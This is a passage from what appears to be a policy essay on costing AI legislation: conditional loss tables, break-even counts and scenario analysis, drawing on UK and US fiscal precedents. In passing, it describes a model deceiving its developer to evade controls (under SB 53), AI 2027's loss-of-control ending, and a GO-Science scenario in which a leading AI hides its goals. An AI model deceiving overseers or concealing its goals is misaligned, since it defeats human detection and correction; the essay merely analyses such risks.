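The third official precedent concerns a catastrophe. The Treasury Department, which runs the federal terrorism insurance program, collects data from insurers every year. One question in its 2024 request describes a hypothetical car bomb, containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The question also gives the wind speed and direction and the area over which the cesium spreads, about 10 kilometers downwind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the question at length.

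Each insurer then had to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and claims by injured workers, assuming medical costs for every employee in the affected area. The question covers only the cost of a single attack, so an insurer could answer without any view on how likely such an attack is. Because the details are the same for every insurer, Treasury can compare the answers and add them up.

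No state or federal agency routinely asks AI developers or their insurers what they would owe in a specified scenario. An agency could name a model, a flaw and a date, and put that question to each insurer. The answers would show whether the same few companies would have to pay most of the claims, which a probability alone can't.

For the example bill, a conditional table adds little on catastrophes. The invented loss is $1 billion, so the only row that matters, "if 1 catastrophe, then $1 billion", just repeats the assumption. The Treasury question is worth asking because the cost of the attack is unknown. A table with several rows suits harms that happen many times, such as the example bill's ordinary incidents.

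### Building the example bill's table

The first step is to define an incident. Suppose that, for the invented bill, it means an event in which the failure or misuse of an AI system causes somebody a financial loss. Adding a minimum loss to the definition would change both the number of incidents and their average cost. In the invented figures, half of all incidents cost more than $1 million, and those average $14.4 million. Ten incidents of any size, at an average of $7.4 million, would cost $74 million, and the five above $1 million would account for $72 million of that. But an analyst who took the count from a source with no minimum and the average from a source with a $1 million minimum would get 10 × $14.4 million, or $144 million, about double the correct total.

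The next step is to estimate the cost of one incident. Official figures differ greatly even for something as familiar as a year in prison. For 2023, Virginia's budget office put it at $48,958 and its corrections department at $42,432. Illinois used $11,225 because it counted only costs that rise with each extra prisoner, such as food and laundry. An analyst estimating the cost of AI incidents would face the same choice between the full cost of an incident and the extra cost that AI caused.

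The invented losses also require a choice between the median of $1 million and the mean of $7.4 million. They follow a lognormal distribution in which the standard deviation of the logarithms (sigma) is 2, so the mean is e^(sigma²/2) = e² ≈ 7.4 times the median.

The last two steps are to multiply and to state the period, which here is one year.

| Ordinary incidents in one year | Count × median | Middle of the possible totals | Count × mean |
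|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $7.4 million |
| 10 | $10 million | about $40 million | $74 million |
| 100 | $100 million | about $630 million | $739 million |

All of these figures come from the invented bill. The third column is a numerical approximation of the median total.

Multiplying the median cost by the number of incidents is a mistake, because ten incidents will usually include at least one expensive one, and their total is typically about four times the $10 million in the second column. Multiplying the mean gives the right average, but the total for ten incidents is still below that average roughly seven times in ten. With 100 incidents, the median total is much closer to the average because there are usually several big losses among them. A better table would show the last two columns, labeled "typical" and "average".

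### How far the total can stray

The number of incidents and the cost of each one are both uncertain, and insurers have a standard way to combine them. Carpenter and colleagues borrow it from the literature on cyber-insurance and apply it to AI. In the simplest version, incidents arrive at random at a steady average rate, and the cost of each is an independent draw from the same distribution. The total S is then a random sum, meaning a random number N of random losses X. If N is independent of the losses, its mean and variance are:

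Mean of S = (mean of N) × (mean of X)

Variance of S = (mean of N) × (variance of X) + (variance of N) × (mean of X)²

The first term of the variance comes from not knowing what each incident will cost, and the second from not knowing how many there will be. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical spread around the mean.

The cost of a single invented incident in the example bill has a standard deviation of $54 million, more than seven times the mean. If incidents arrive at random at an average of 10 a year, the expected total cost for a year is $74 million, with a standard deviation of $173 million. Uncertainty about the number of incidents contributes only 2% of the variance. If the average rate is known, better guesses at next year's exact count would barely improve the forecast of the total, and an analyst's time is better spent estimating the size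 of the largest losses.

The rate of AI incidents is unknown, though. Suppose instead that 1, 10 and 100 incidents are equally likely. The expected count is then 37, the expected total is $273 million and the standard deviation is $466 million. About half of the variance now comes from the count, and a conditional table shows this half by listing each count separately. The other half comes from variation in the cost per incident, which the table leaves out unless the analyst also shows a spread within each row.

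The formula assumes a steady rate of incidents, which AI may not have because the number of users and the abilities of models keep changing. Carpenter and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that nobody can write down the distribution of losses without some idea of what could go wrong. They argue that many AI harms are ones no analyst has yet imagined. If so, a table built from past incidents would leave out the costliest kinds, and its averages would be too low in every row.

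### Does the cost grow in proportion?

The average total cost grows in proportion to the number of incidents as long as the average cost per incident stays the same. Later incidents may cost less if companies learn from the first few and limit the damage, or more if the specialists who clean up after attacks are already busy.

Prison costs can jump suddenly as the number of prisoners grows. The Illinois analysts divide costs into those that rise with every prisoner, those that rise when the state must hire more guards, and those, such as buildings, that rise only after a large increase in prisoners. Ten extra prisoners might add little more than the cost of their meals, while a thousand might require a new wing. Arkansas analysts call a bill's effect "minimal" if it would affect fewer than 10 offenders a year, and they add construction costs only when the state would need new beds.

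The length of time a table covers can also make cost disproportionate to the number of incidents. One part of a 2023 Arkansas bill made prisoners serve more of their sentences. Analysts projected one extra inmate in 2024, 553 in 2028 and 1,465 in 2033, because each year's prisoners would still be in prison when the next year's arrived. The projected yearly cost rose from $23,331 to $34.2 million, although the rule stayed the same. AI harms that last, such as stolen personal data that criminals keep reusing, could build up in the same way, in which case a one-year table would miss most of the cost.

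Data on stolen records are the closest real test of a conditional table for digital harm. Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* used 191 insurance claims to produce a table of expected losses by number of records stolen. The expected cost was about $25,000 for a breach of 100 records and about $8.9 million for one of 100 million, so it rose about 350 times while the number of records rose a million times. Multiplying the number of records by the average loss across all the claims, 58 cents a record, would have put the small breach at $58, over 400 times too low, and the large one at $58 million, more than six times too high.

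Verizon's table also gave a range for each row, which few fiscal tables do. For a breach of 1,000 records, the expected loss was about $67,000, but a single company could plausibly lose anything from about $3,000 to $1.5 million.

The dollar amounts are now out of date, but newer figures also show the cost per record falling as breaches grow. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* put the average breach at $4.88 million in a sample with no breach larger than about 113,000 records, so the average cost was at least $43 a record. In a separate analysis, breaches of 50 to 60 million records cost $375 million on average, or about $7 a record. IBM's figures are far higher than Verizon's because IBM interviews companies and counts costs such as lost customers, while Verizon counted only losses recorded in insurance claims.

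These studies measure how cost grows with the size of one breach, while a table of incidents measures how cost grows with the number of separate events. People confuse the two when a table counts victims. If one attack reaches 100 companies and the table counts each as an incident, it is measuring the size of one event, and the breach data suggest that multiplying the cost per incident by 100 will overstate the total. Multiplying is reasonable when 100 attackers each hit one company.

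### When one flaw causes many incidents

Many companies now build on the same few AI models, so one flaw could cause failures at all of them on the same day. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A cost table could count that as one incident or 8.5 million, depending on the unit. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

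Shared causes don't change the average yearly cost, but they change how the cost is spread across years. Two invented cases for the example bill show this. In the first, incidents are unrelated and average 10 a year. In the second, a shared flaw causes 100 incidents at once about once a decade, and there are no incidents in other years. Both cases average 10 incidents and $74 million a year. But in the second case no year has 10 incidents, so the table's row for 10 incidents never applies. Nine years in ten cost nothing, and the tenth costs $739 million on average. The standard deviation of the yearly total rises from $173 million to $280 million, even if the sizes of the losses within the cluster are unrelated, and it rises further if the flaw makes them all large together.

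One hundred incidents are much less likely than 10 if the incidents are unrelated, but not if they come from a flaw that many companies share. Legislators will naturally assume that 100 is much less likely in either case. An analyst can account for this by splitting the table in two, with one part for separate incidents and one for a single flaw that affects 10 or 100 companies, each with its own cost per company.

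### What counts as an incident

The counts in a conditional table are assumptions, but readers will compare them with any real counts they can find. The best-known source of real counts is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. It defines an incident as a case in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Stanford University's annual AI Index report used the database to count 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

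At about 55% a year, the count grows tenfold in a little over five years, enough to move one whole row in the example bill's table. Some of the growth must come from more use of AI and more attention from journalists, since the database depends on public reports. Companies rarely announce failures that nobody outside noticed, so the true number is surely higher. The database also lists a new case under an old entry if it has the same cause, kind of harm and AI system. That rule is sensible for a library of distinct failures, but in a cost table it means that a scam that hit one family and one that hit thousands may both count once.

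Multiplying these counts by a cost per incident from a breach study would not give a meaningful total, because the counts and the costs describe different sets of events. Many entries concern harms with no obvious price, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match or a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl. Multiplying 362 by the example bill's invented mean, for instance, would give a meaningless $2.7 billion.

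Near misses cause a similar problem. The OECD separates AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly do so. California's SB 53 includes some of both under the term "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds it lists require injury, death or a catastrophe that has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. A report of such an incident is valuable to a regulator, but the incident has cost almost nothing when the report arrives. If the count includes near misses, the table must use a lower average cost per incident, or it will overstate the total.

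The largest dispute of 2026 over what counts as an AI incident concerns Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's "FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft" (November 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" (November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

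Whether this was an AI incident depends on the rule. If any involvement of AI is enough, it counts. If AI must have been necessary for the loss, it counts only if the thieves couldn't have managed without the tool, which outsiders can't easily judge. A third rule would count only the part of the loss that AI added, which is the most logical measure but the hardest to estimate.

The choice affects the cost far more than the count. If 100 incidents average $7.4 million, the example bill's invented figure, adding the Binance theft raises the count by 1% and the average to about $70 million. That one disputed case would increase the cost in every row of the table more than ninefold. Under the example bill's invented distribution, a loss that size would occur about once in 160,000 incidents. Either the theft belongs with the catastrophes, which the example bill prices separately, or real losses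 have a heavier tail than the invented ones. An analyst should show the table with and without the case and say who disputes what.

### A table with no likelihoods

The main objection to conditional tables is that they leave out probability, which is what legislators most need to know. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and a conditional table gives only the severity. Ten incidents a year and a hundred incidents a year get the same space, even if the second is a thousand times less likely.

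Readers will tend to take the middle row as the expected outcome, but the analyst picks the rows. The middle row of the example bill's table is $74 million if the rows are 1, 10 and 100 incidents, and $739 million if they are 10, 100 and 1,000. An advocate could therefore change the middle figure tenfold without writing a false number. Kentucky's rows come from a statute, so no analyst can choose them to help or hurt a particular bill, but the same rows then apply to rare and common crimes.

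Every estimate of total cost contains a guess about how often incidents will happen, and a table makes that guess easier to see and dispute. A member who doubted the 50 percent chance behind CBO's single figure for hazardous spills would have had to find that assumption in the text and redo the arithmetic. With a table, the member could have read the cost from a different row.

Kentucky provides a small example of how that argument can go. In 2024 its legislature considered the Safer Kentucky Act, which would increase penalties for a range of crimes. The highest category on the state's cost form is "significant", which means $1 million or more. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group, combined cost data from an older version of the bill's official statement with the number of people already serving sentences for the felonies in the bill. WEKU's *Fiscal report says Safer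 Kentucky Act would cost state* (2024) reported the resulting estimate of more than $1 billion over ten years. Anyone who thought this too high could dispute either the cost per prisoner or the number of prisoners.

That defense holds only if somebody does the extra work, and in Kentucky an outside group with a position on the bill did it. The defense also doesn't excuse an analyst who has a decent estimate of frequency and leaves it out, since that is the most useful number. Kentucky's law rightly requires data on similar crimes first and allows the assumed counts only as a fallback.

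Better design can meet some of the objection. One option is to print only the cost of a single unit, as Iowa does and as CBO does with its 0.1 point, which leaves no middle row to mistake for a forecast. For heavy-tailed losses, however, the cost of one incident doesn't show how totals behave. In the example bill, a single incident typically costs $1 million, but a hundred typically cost about $630 million, not $100 million. Another option is a fuller table that includes a row for zero incidents, prints last year's recorded count beside the rows, and states above them that they are not equally likely. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity first when it sorts systems into risk classes. On that reading, a conditional table is a reasonable place to start, as long as frequency comes next.

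## How many incidents a bill must prevent to pay for itself

The break-even count is the number of incidents a bill must prevent for its benefits to equal its cost. An analyst can calculate it by dividing the cost of the bill by the average cost of an incident, without estimating how often incidents happen. Legislators can then compare the count with what they believe about the risk. A conditional table instead shows the cost of an assumed number of incidents.

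### From a count to a share

Suppose a bill costs C a year and prevents n incidents a year, each of which would have cost L on average. It saves n × L and breaks even when n × L = C, so:

Break-even count = C ÷ L

The dollar figures in this example are invented. The bill costs $40 million a year and an ordinary incident costs $7.4 million on average, so the bill must prevent about 5.4 ordinary incidents a year to pay for itself. For catastrophes that cost $1 billion each, it must prevent 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years.

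The count leaves open whether there are that many incidents to prevent. To find out, the analyst divides by the baseline rate, the number of incidents expected each year without the bill, which for rare events has to come from a forecast:

Share to prevent = C ÷ (baseline rate × L)

| Harm (all figures invented) | Expected yearly loss without the bill | Share the bill must prevent |
|---|---|---|
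| 1 ordinary incident a year | $7.4 million | 541% |
| 10 ordinary incidents a year | $74 million | 54% |
| 100 ordinary incidents a year | $739 million | 5.4% |
| 1 catastrophe in 100 years | $10 million | 400% |
| 1 catastrophe in 50 years | $20 million | 200% |
| 1 catastrophe in 10 years | $100 million | 40% |

A share above 100% means the bill cannot pay for itself by preventing that harm alone. The example bill assumes a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, or about one catastrophe in 50 years. At that rate, preventing every catastrophe would cover half the bill's cost, and preventing 2.7 ordinary incidents a year would cover the rest. If there are 10 ordinary incidents a year, the bill would also break even by cutting both harms by 43%.

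The table shows when the method can settle an argument despite uncertainty about how often incidents happen. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, the bill would have to prevent 200% of expected catastrophes to pay for itself, and if the chance is 0.2%, it would have to prevent 2,000%. Both are impossible, so the bill fails on catastrophes alone whichever figure is right. For ordinary incidents, the bill would have to prevent more than half of them if there are 10 a year but only one in eighteen if there are 100, so the analyst has to go back and estimate the rate.

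The count of 5.4 also assumes that the bill prevents a typical mix of incidents. In the invented distribution, the half of incidents that cost less than $1 million average about $340,000. A bill that stopped only those would need to prevent nearly 120 a year, while one that stopped only the costlier half would need to prevent fewer than three. Safety rules that catch careless mistakes may well be better at stopping cheap incidents than costly ones. Even with a typical mix, preventing 5.4 incidents a year covers the bill's cost only on average over many years. In a typical year, it takes about ten.

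### Guidance in Washington

Circular A-4 contains the main official US instructions for how federal agencies should analyze the costs and benefits of their rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued it in 2003 (OMB, 2003). Cordes (2026) explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the government rescinded a 2023 revision in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text. Under that text, an agency that cannot quantify an important benefit should ask how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost, which is called a threshold or break-even analysis.

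The Department of Homeland Security has often used this method for security rules. It describes an attack, estimates its cost and calculates how often the rule would have to prevent one to pay for itself. The example bill's "one catastrophe every 25 years" has the same form.

Such phrases are easy to misread because the timing of the prevented loss matters. Circular A-4 requires agencies to discount future amounts at both 3% and 7% a year, as OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms. At 7%, avoiding a $1 billion loss at the end of year 25 is worth about $184 million today, while 25 yearly payments of $40 million are worth about $466 million. The bill would fall well short of paying for itself at 7%, and would also fall short at 3%. It breaks even only if it removes a 4% chance of catastrophe in every year, including the first.

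Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House office that reviews federal rules from 2009 to 2012, has made the best-known case for break-even analysis. He argues that officials who see a precise cost beside a list of unquantified benefits have only intuition to guide them. Asking how large the benefits must be to justify the cost gives them a definite question, which they can often answer with a rough upper or lower bound. If a rule must save two lives a year to break even and everyone agrees that it will save at least ten, nobody needs a better estimate. Sunstein accepts that the method cannot settle cases where nobody can defend a bound.

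Without a break-even count, the benefits may go unquantified. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes a rule for which the Environmental Protection Agency discussed the health benefits only in words because it considered the estimates too uncertain. A break-even count would at least have given readers the number of illnesses or deaths the rule had to prevent to justify its cost.

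### The Online Safety Act's 1.3%

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms and search engines to reduce illegal content and protect children from harmful content. The government could not say how much harm the Act would prevent, so *The Online Safety Act* (2024), by the UK's technology department (DSIT), calculated how much it would have to prevent to cover its costs of about £3 billion over ten years. The department estimated the total cost of seven harms, including online fraud, cyberstalking and child sexual abuse with an online element, and found that the Act would have to eliminate 1.3% of that total, or £345 million a year, within a range of 0.9% to 1.7%.

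The department also published benefit-cost ratios of 2.3 if the Act cuts harm by 3% and 3.8 if it cuts harm by 5%. Each ratio is the assumed reduction divided by the break-even reduction of 1.3%, so the ratios add no new information. Readers could mistake them for findings, although the 3% and 5% were illustrative assumptions.

The share was higher in earlier assessments. It was 3.1% for the draft bill, according to the UK government's *The Online Safety Bill*, and 2.1% in the 2022 assessment. Between 2022 and 2024 the estimated cost of the law rose from £2.5 billion to £2.8 billion. *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, explains that the share still fell because the estimated cost of online harm over ten years rose from £135 billion to £254 billion, mainly due to a much higher count of cyberstalking.

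The 2024 assessment took its new count from a crime survey that asked, among other things, whether anyone had sent the respondent more than one obscene or threatening message. The earlier assessment had relied on stalking offences that police flagged as online. The survey gave 807,000 victims a year. At the assessment's £29,690 per victim, before inflation, cyberstalking costs about £24 billion a year. Scaled up in the same way as the other harms, it makes up around £215 billion of the £254 billion. If cyberstalking is left out, the Act would have to cut the remaining harm by around 8% to break even.

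DSIT calls its approach very conservative because it could price only some online harms. Leaving out the others does lower the estimate, but the harms it did price include crimes that would have happened anyway. For example, the department estimated the cost of modern slavery with an online element by multiplying 90 police-flagged cases by £399,000. It says this involves no judgement about what would have happened without the online component. Better moderation might have prevented some of those cases, but probably not all of them.

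The RPC thought a break-even analysis was reasonable where benefits are so hard to price. But it objected that most of the harm in the calculation was already criminal, and asked why existing laws and police work were not enough. It also pointed out that the department itself acknowledged having little evidence that the benefits would cover the costs. That caveat is missing from the short official summary. The UK government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) says the Act must prevent "just 1.3% of online harms". The word "just" implies that 1.3% will be easy to achieve, which the analysis did not show.

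### Martyn's Law and the missing attacks

The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law, requires venues to prepare for terrorist attacks. The Home Office's *Martyn's Law Impact Assessment* (2023), on the draft bill, said it was impossible to predict the number of future attacks or measure how the law would change them. To give a sense of scale, it noted that terrorist attacks in the UK killed 47 British nationals between 2011 and 2021. At a minimum economic cost of £2.7 million per death, preventing all 47 would have been worth £126.7 million.

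The draft law would have cost about £2.7 billion over ten years, net of a small saving from reduced ordinary crime. If each prevented death is valued at £2.7 million, the law would have had to prevent about 1,000 deaths to pay for itself on prevented deaths alone. That is more than twenty times the number that had occurred in a period of similar length.

Whether the bill pays for itself depends on the assumed cost of a death or an attack. The Home Office stressed that its figure left out injuries and indirect effects, such as lost economic output. For the five attacks of 2017, DSIT gives direct costs of £172 million and a separate RAND Europe estimate of indirect losses of up to £3.4 billion. By the final bill, the government had raised the minimum capacity of covered venues from 100 people to 200, which helped reduce the net cost to £1.8 billion. Counting only direct costs, that version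 would have to prevent a year like 2017 about ten times in a decade to pay for itself. If indirect losses were £3.4 billion, preventing one such year would pay for the law about twice over.

RPC's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024) rated the final cost-benefit analysis "weak" and found no evidence that the measures would prevent terrorism. It also raised the possibility of displacement, where attackers move to less protected places such as public streets. A break-even count must therefore exclude incidents that only move elsewhere. An AI law would have the same problem if thieves switched from a regulated model to an unregulated one.

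The weak cost-benefit analysis did not stop the bill. The committee's formal verdict covers only the estimated cost to business and the analysis of small firms. RPC's *Martyn's Law* (2023) rated the draft assessment "not fit for purpose" because of the small-business part. The final assessment passed after the Home Office improved that part, although its analysis of costs and benefits was still rated "weak".

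MPs on the Home Affairs Committee expressed "serious concerns about the proportionality of the Bill", especially for smaller venues, in *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) draft Bill* (2023). The Independent's *New security laws prompted by Manchester Arena bombing* reported their warning that the costs could close village halls, restaurants and small businesses. The law firm DAC Beachcroft picked out a more useful figure from the committee's inquiry, that 10 of the 37 late-stage plots the authorities had stopped since 2017 were aimed at premises the law would cover.

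That figure suggests that if future plots follow the same pattern, even a perfectly effective law could stop only about 27% of them, so it could not meet a break-even share above 27%. The same check applies to AI bills that cover only a few large developers. At 10 ordinary incidents a year, the example bill must prevent 54% of them to break even. If the companies it covers were involved in only a quarter of incidents, it could not pay for itself by preventing ordinary incidents, however well it worked.

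Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, questioned whether prevention was the right thing to count. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he said the bill was really about dealing with the aftermath of an attack. His *IRTL Note on draft Terrorism Protection of Premises Bill* (2023) adds that nobody can judge a law's effectiveness without knowing its purpose. Training staff to evacuate a building may save lives without preventing any attack.

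The formula also applies to this case if L is the reduction in cost per incident instead of the full cost. Suppose the example bill prevented no ordinary incidents but halved the cost of each one, for instance through faster reporting. It would save $3.7 million per incident and break even at about 10.8 incidents a year. All these figures are invented.

### Why a low count can mislead

A large enough loss makes almost any rule look worth its cost. If the example bill's catastrophe cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the bill would need to prevent only one every 2,500 years to pay for itself. Few legislators would consider that a demanding requirement, but the bill can meet it only if such catastrophes would otherwise happen at least that often. If one would happen only every 10,000 years, a bill that prevented every one would recover a quarter of its cost.

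Sponsors of different bills can also count the same prevented catastrophe as a benefit. If ten bills each cost an invented $40 million a year, like the example bill, each would need to prevent one catastrophe every 25 years to pay for itself. Together they would need to prevent one every two and a half years, which is twenty times the invented rate of catastrophes. Each sponsor's figure would be correct, but a legislature that approved all ten would lose most of the money it spent on them.

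The deeper objection is that break-even analysis still depends on how often incidents happen. To decide whether preventing 5.4 incidents a year is plausible, a member must estimate how many would happen without the bill and how many of those it would stop. The analyst usually knows more but leaves both estimates to the member, and a phrase like "just 1.3%" implies that the threshold is easy to meet.

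Sunstein's defense partly answers this objection. Any vote on a safety bill involves such a judgement, and it is better for members to judge a stated number than to judge without one. That works when the break-even share is close to zero or above 100%. In between, the method needs a baseline rate and some evidence of effectiveness. Without them, an advocate can cite a number that sounds small, and an opponent has nothing definite to dispute. An analyst should never print the break-even count without the share, and should give the share for more than one baseline rate if the rate is uncertain.

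Experience doesn't easily correct a bad judgement either. *Evaluation approaches for the protection of venues and public spaces from terrorism*, from the British security research center CREST, describes the problem of "measuring a negative". To evaluate a security measure, somebody has to estimate what would have happened without it. If the example bill passed and no catastrophe followed for ten years, its supporters would credit the bill, even though ten years without a catastrophe would have been the more likely outcome anyway.

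### Break-even tests for AI

The Online Safety Act is probably the closest official example to an AI law, since it covers AI-generated content that users post. The RPC asked the government how the rules would keep up with such content and whether the content needed specific measures. It also warned that AI is changing so quickly that a law's effects over ten years are hard to estimate. The 1.3% figure rests on a forecast that online harm will grow by 3% a year, which the department based on trends such as internet use. If AI makes fraud much cheaper to commit, harm could grow faster and the break-even share would fall, even if the Act did nothing to stop the new frauds.

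The federal FRONTIER Act's rule that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk is something like a break-even test for individual models. Read literally, it sets the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe at the model's expected benefit divided by the loss it would cause. A hypothetical model with benefits of $200 million a year would pass if its yearly chance of causing a $1 billion catastrophe were below 20%. One with benefits of $2 billion a year would pass even if it were certain to cause such a catastrophe every year.

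Few members who voted for the bill would want that result. The private verifiers who apply the test could avoid it by assuming a loss much larger than the statutory minimum, putting a high value on deaths, or counting only the benefits that a safer version of the model could not provide.

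## Scenarios and how they are mistaken for forecasts

A conditional table and a break-even count both need a loss of roughly known size. When nobody knows what the loss would look like, an analyst has to describe it first, and that description is a scenario. Writing a scenario doesn't require an agreed probability. This makes scenarios suitable for AI risk, but it also makes them misleading, because most readers assume a likelihood when the writer doesn't give one.

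### Three kinds of scenario

Scenario writers choose a range of plausible futures for how they differ from one another. Legislators can take each future in turn and look for provisions that would fail or do nothing in it. As with the rows of a conditional table, they cannot average the futures or treat the middle one as the expected outcome.

A reasonable worst case is one bad future that planners prepare for. The UK's National Risk Register defines it, roughly, as the worst plausible form of a risk after excluding highly unlikely versions. It can support decisions about capacity, such as how many hospital beds to hold in reserve or how large a compensation fund to create. In early 2020 the UK's reasonable worst case for Covid was 820,000 deaths. PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock Was Warned Of 'Reasonable Worst-Case Scenario' Of 820,000 UK Deaths* quotes the former health secretary telling MPs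 that "we planned for it". A worst case cannot show the average benefit of a law. It also depends on an unstated judgment about probability, because someone decided which versions were too unlikely to include.

A detailed story follows one chain of events, often with dates and named actors. It can expose gaps in a law, such as a regulator with no power to order a shutdown. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and, in one of its two endings, lose control of the resulting AI. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. The title looks like a forecast, but when the story came out, Kokotajlo's median date for its main milestone was 2028.

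### Four fiscal futures and a headline

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, calculated how AI could affect US federal debt over 30 years. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which debt rises from 101% to 175% of GDP, and added productivity growth beyond the small AI gain that CBO already assumes.

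| Future | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
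| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

The three identical results come from a shared assumption and a coincidence, though they look like agreement between independent calculations. Dynan and colleagues assumed the same total output in the job-loss future as in the inequality future, so they did not estimate debt separately for the two. In the last future, growth is twice as fast, but all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly, and the two effects happen to cancel. If workers in the top fifth shared that income, debt would be 94 points lower.

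Even the direction of the result depends on what Congress does. Of the 39 points in the first row, about 30 come from noninterest federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from extra revenue. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so they shrink as a share of a richer economy. Congress would have to tolerate that for decades, and Dynan and colleagues say the improvement may be "illusory". Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that the budget gains only "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", and he neither expects nor recommends such inaction.

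The three economists gave no probabilities for their scenarios because they thought the task "exceedingly difficult". They also left out the future in which AI barely changes the economy, since it would raise no new questions about taxes and spending. That omission is reasonable in a paper about policy responses, but a lawmaker who sees four futures, all with fast growth, may conclude that fast growth is certain.

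The paper is most useful on what Congress can do before anyone knows which scenario will happen. Congress could start a small program for displaced workers now and expand it later, or pass a law that starts help automatically once unemployment stays above a set level. Neither step requires Congress to decide which row of the table is right.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, published a similar exercise in May 2026. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the lab assumed that productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the last decade. Without the surge, debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035. With the surge and full employment, it is 100.3%, about the same as today. If many workers leave the labor force and the government pays each about $5,500 a year, debt reaches around 108%. If it pays each $42,000,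 debt reaches 112%.

Axios told its readers that the scenarios were not predictions. On the same day, Fortune ran the story under a headline that begins "AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis" and adds the condition that Washington abandon displaced workers. Even on that condition, "solve" goes too far, because in the lab's best scenario the debt only stops growing as a share of the economy. The article (Angelo, 2026) explains that the 2.5% is the median expectation in a survey of economists. So the exercise combines a forecast of productivity with assumptions about jobs and benefits. A member who hears that economists expect 2.5% growth could easily believe that they also expect the debt to level off, although, according to Axios, leading thinkers on AI mostly expect lasting job losses.

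The lab's later work lowered expectations further. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), an AI boom would move income from wages, taxed at up to 37%, to companies, taxed at 21%. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, found that the assumed growth rate has by far the largest effect on projected deficits, so the debt projected in scenarios of this kind mostly reflects a belief about growth.

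### Five AI futures for British officials

The 2030 futures from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers, cover much more than the budget. GO-Science built a first set in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how closely countries cooperate. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Staff removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), also from GO-Science, updates the set, adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scores each future from 1 to 5. The table gives three of the six scores.

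| Future | Capability of AI | Security | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A low capability score still means systems much better than today's, and a high security score means few severe failures or attacks.

A legislator can use these scenarios to find weaknesses in a bill, even though GO-Science doesn't give their probabilities. In Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its goals, its failures look isolated and the fixes appear to work. A law that depends on developers to notice and report dangerous incidents would do little there, even if they complied carefully. In Transformation Economy, AI is mostly safe and unemployment reaches recession levels, so a safety law would miss the main harm.

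Other parts of the report do imply likelihoods, though. Its key findings state that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated" toward 2030, whereas in Open Frontier, one of the five futures, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. GO-Science apparently considers that future less likely than the others on this point, but a reader who goes straight to the five narratives would not know this.

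All five futures also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. If Parliament passes a good law, the worst futures should become less likely, and the writers would not be proved wrong if those futures never happened. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote the foreword. Six years earlier, she was one of the epidemic modellers whose scenarios publicly faced this problem.

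### The 4,000-deaths curve

In September 2020 the UK's plans for the autumn relied on a reasonable worst case in which new Covid infections stayed level until the end of October. In a slide dated 20 September, McLean (2020) warned that infections were still rising and would exceed that scenario within days. The health service and the contact-tracing system had sized their plans to the scenario, so officials had in effect treated a planning figure as an upper limit.

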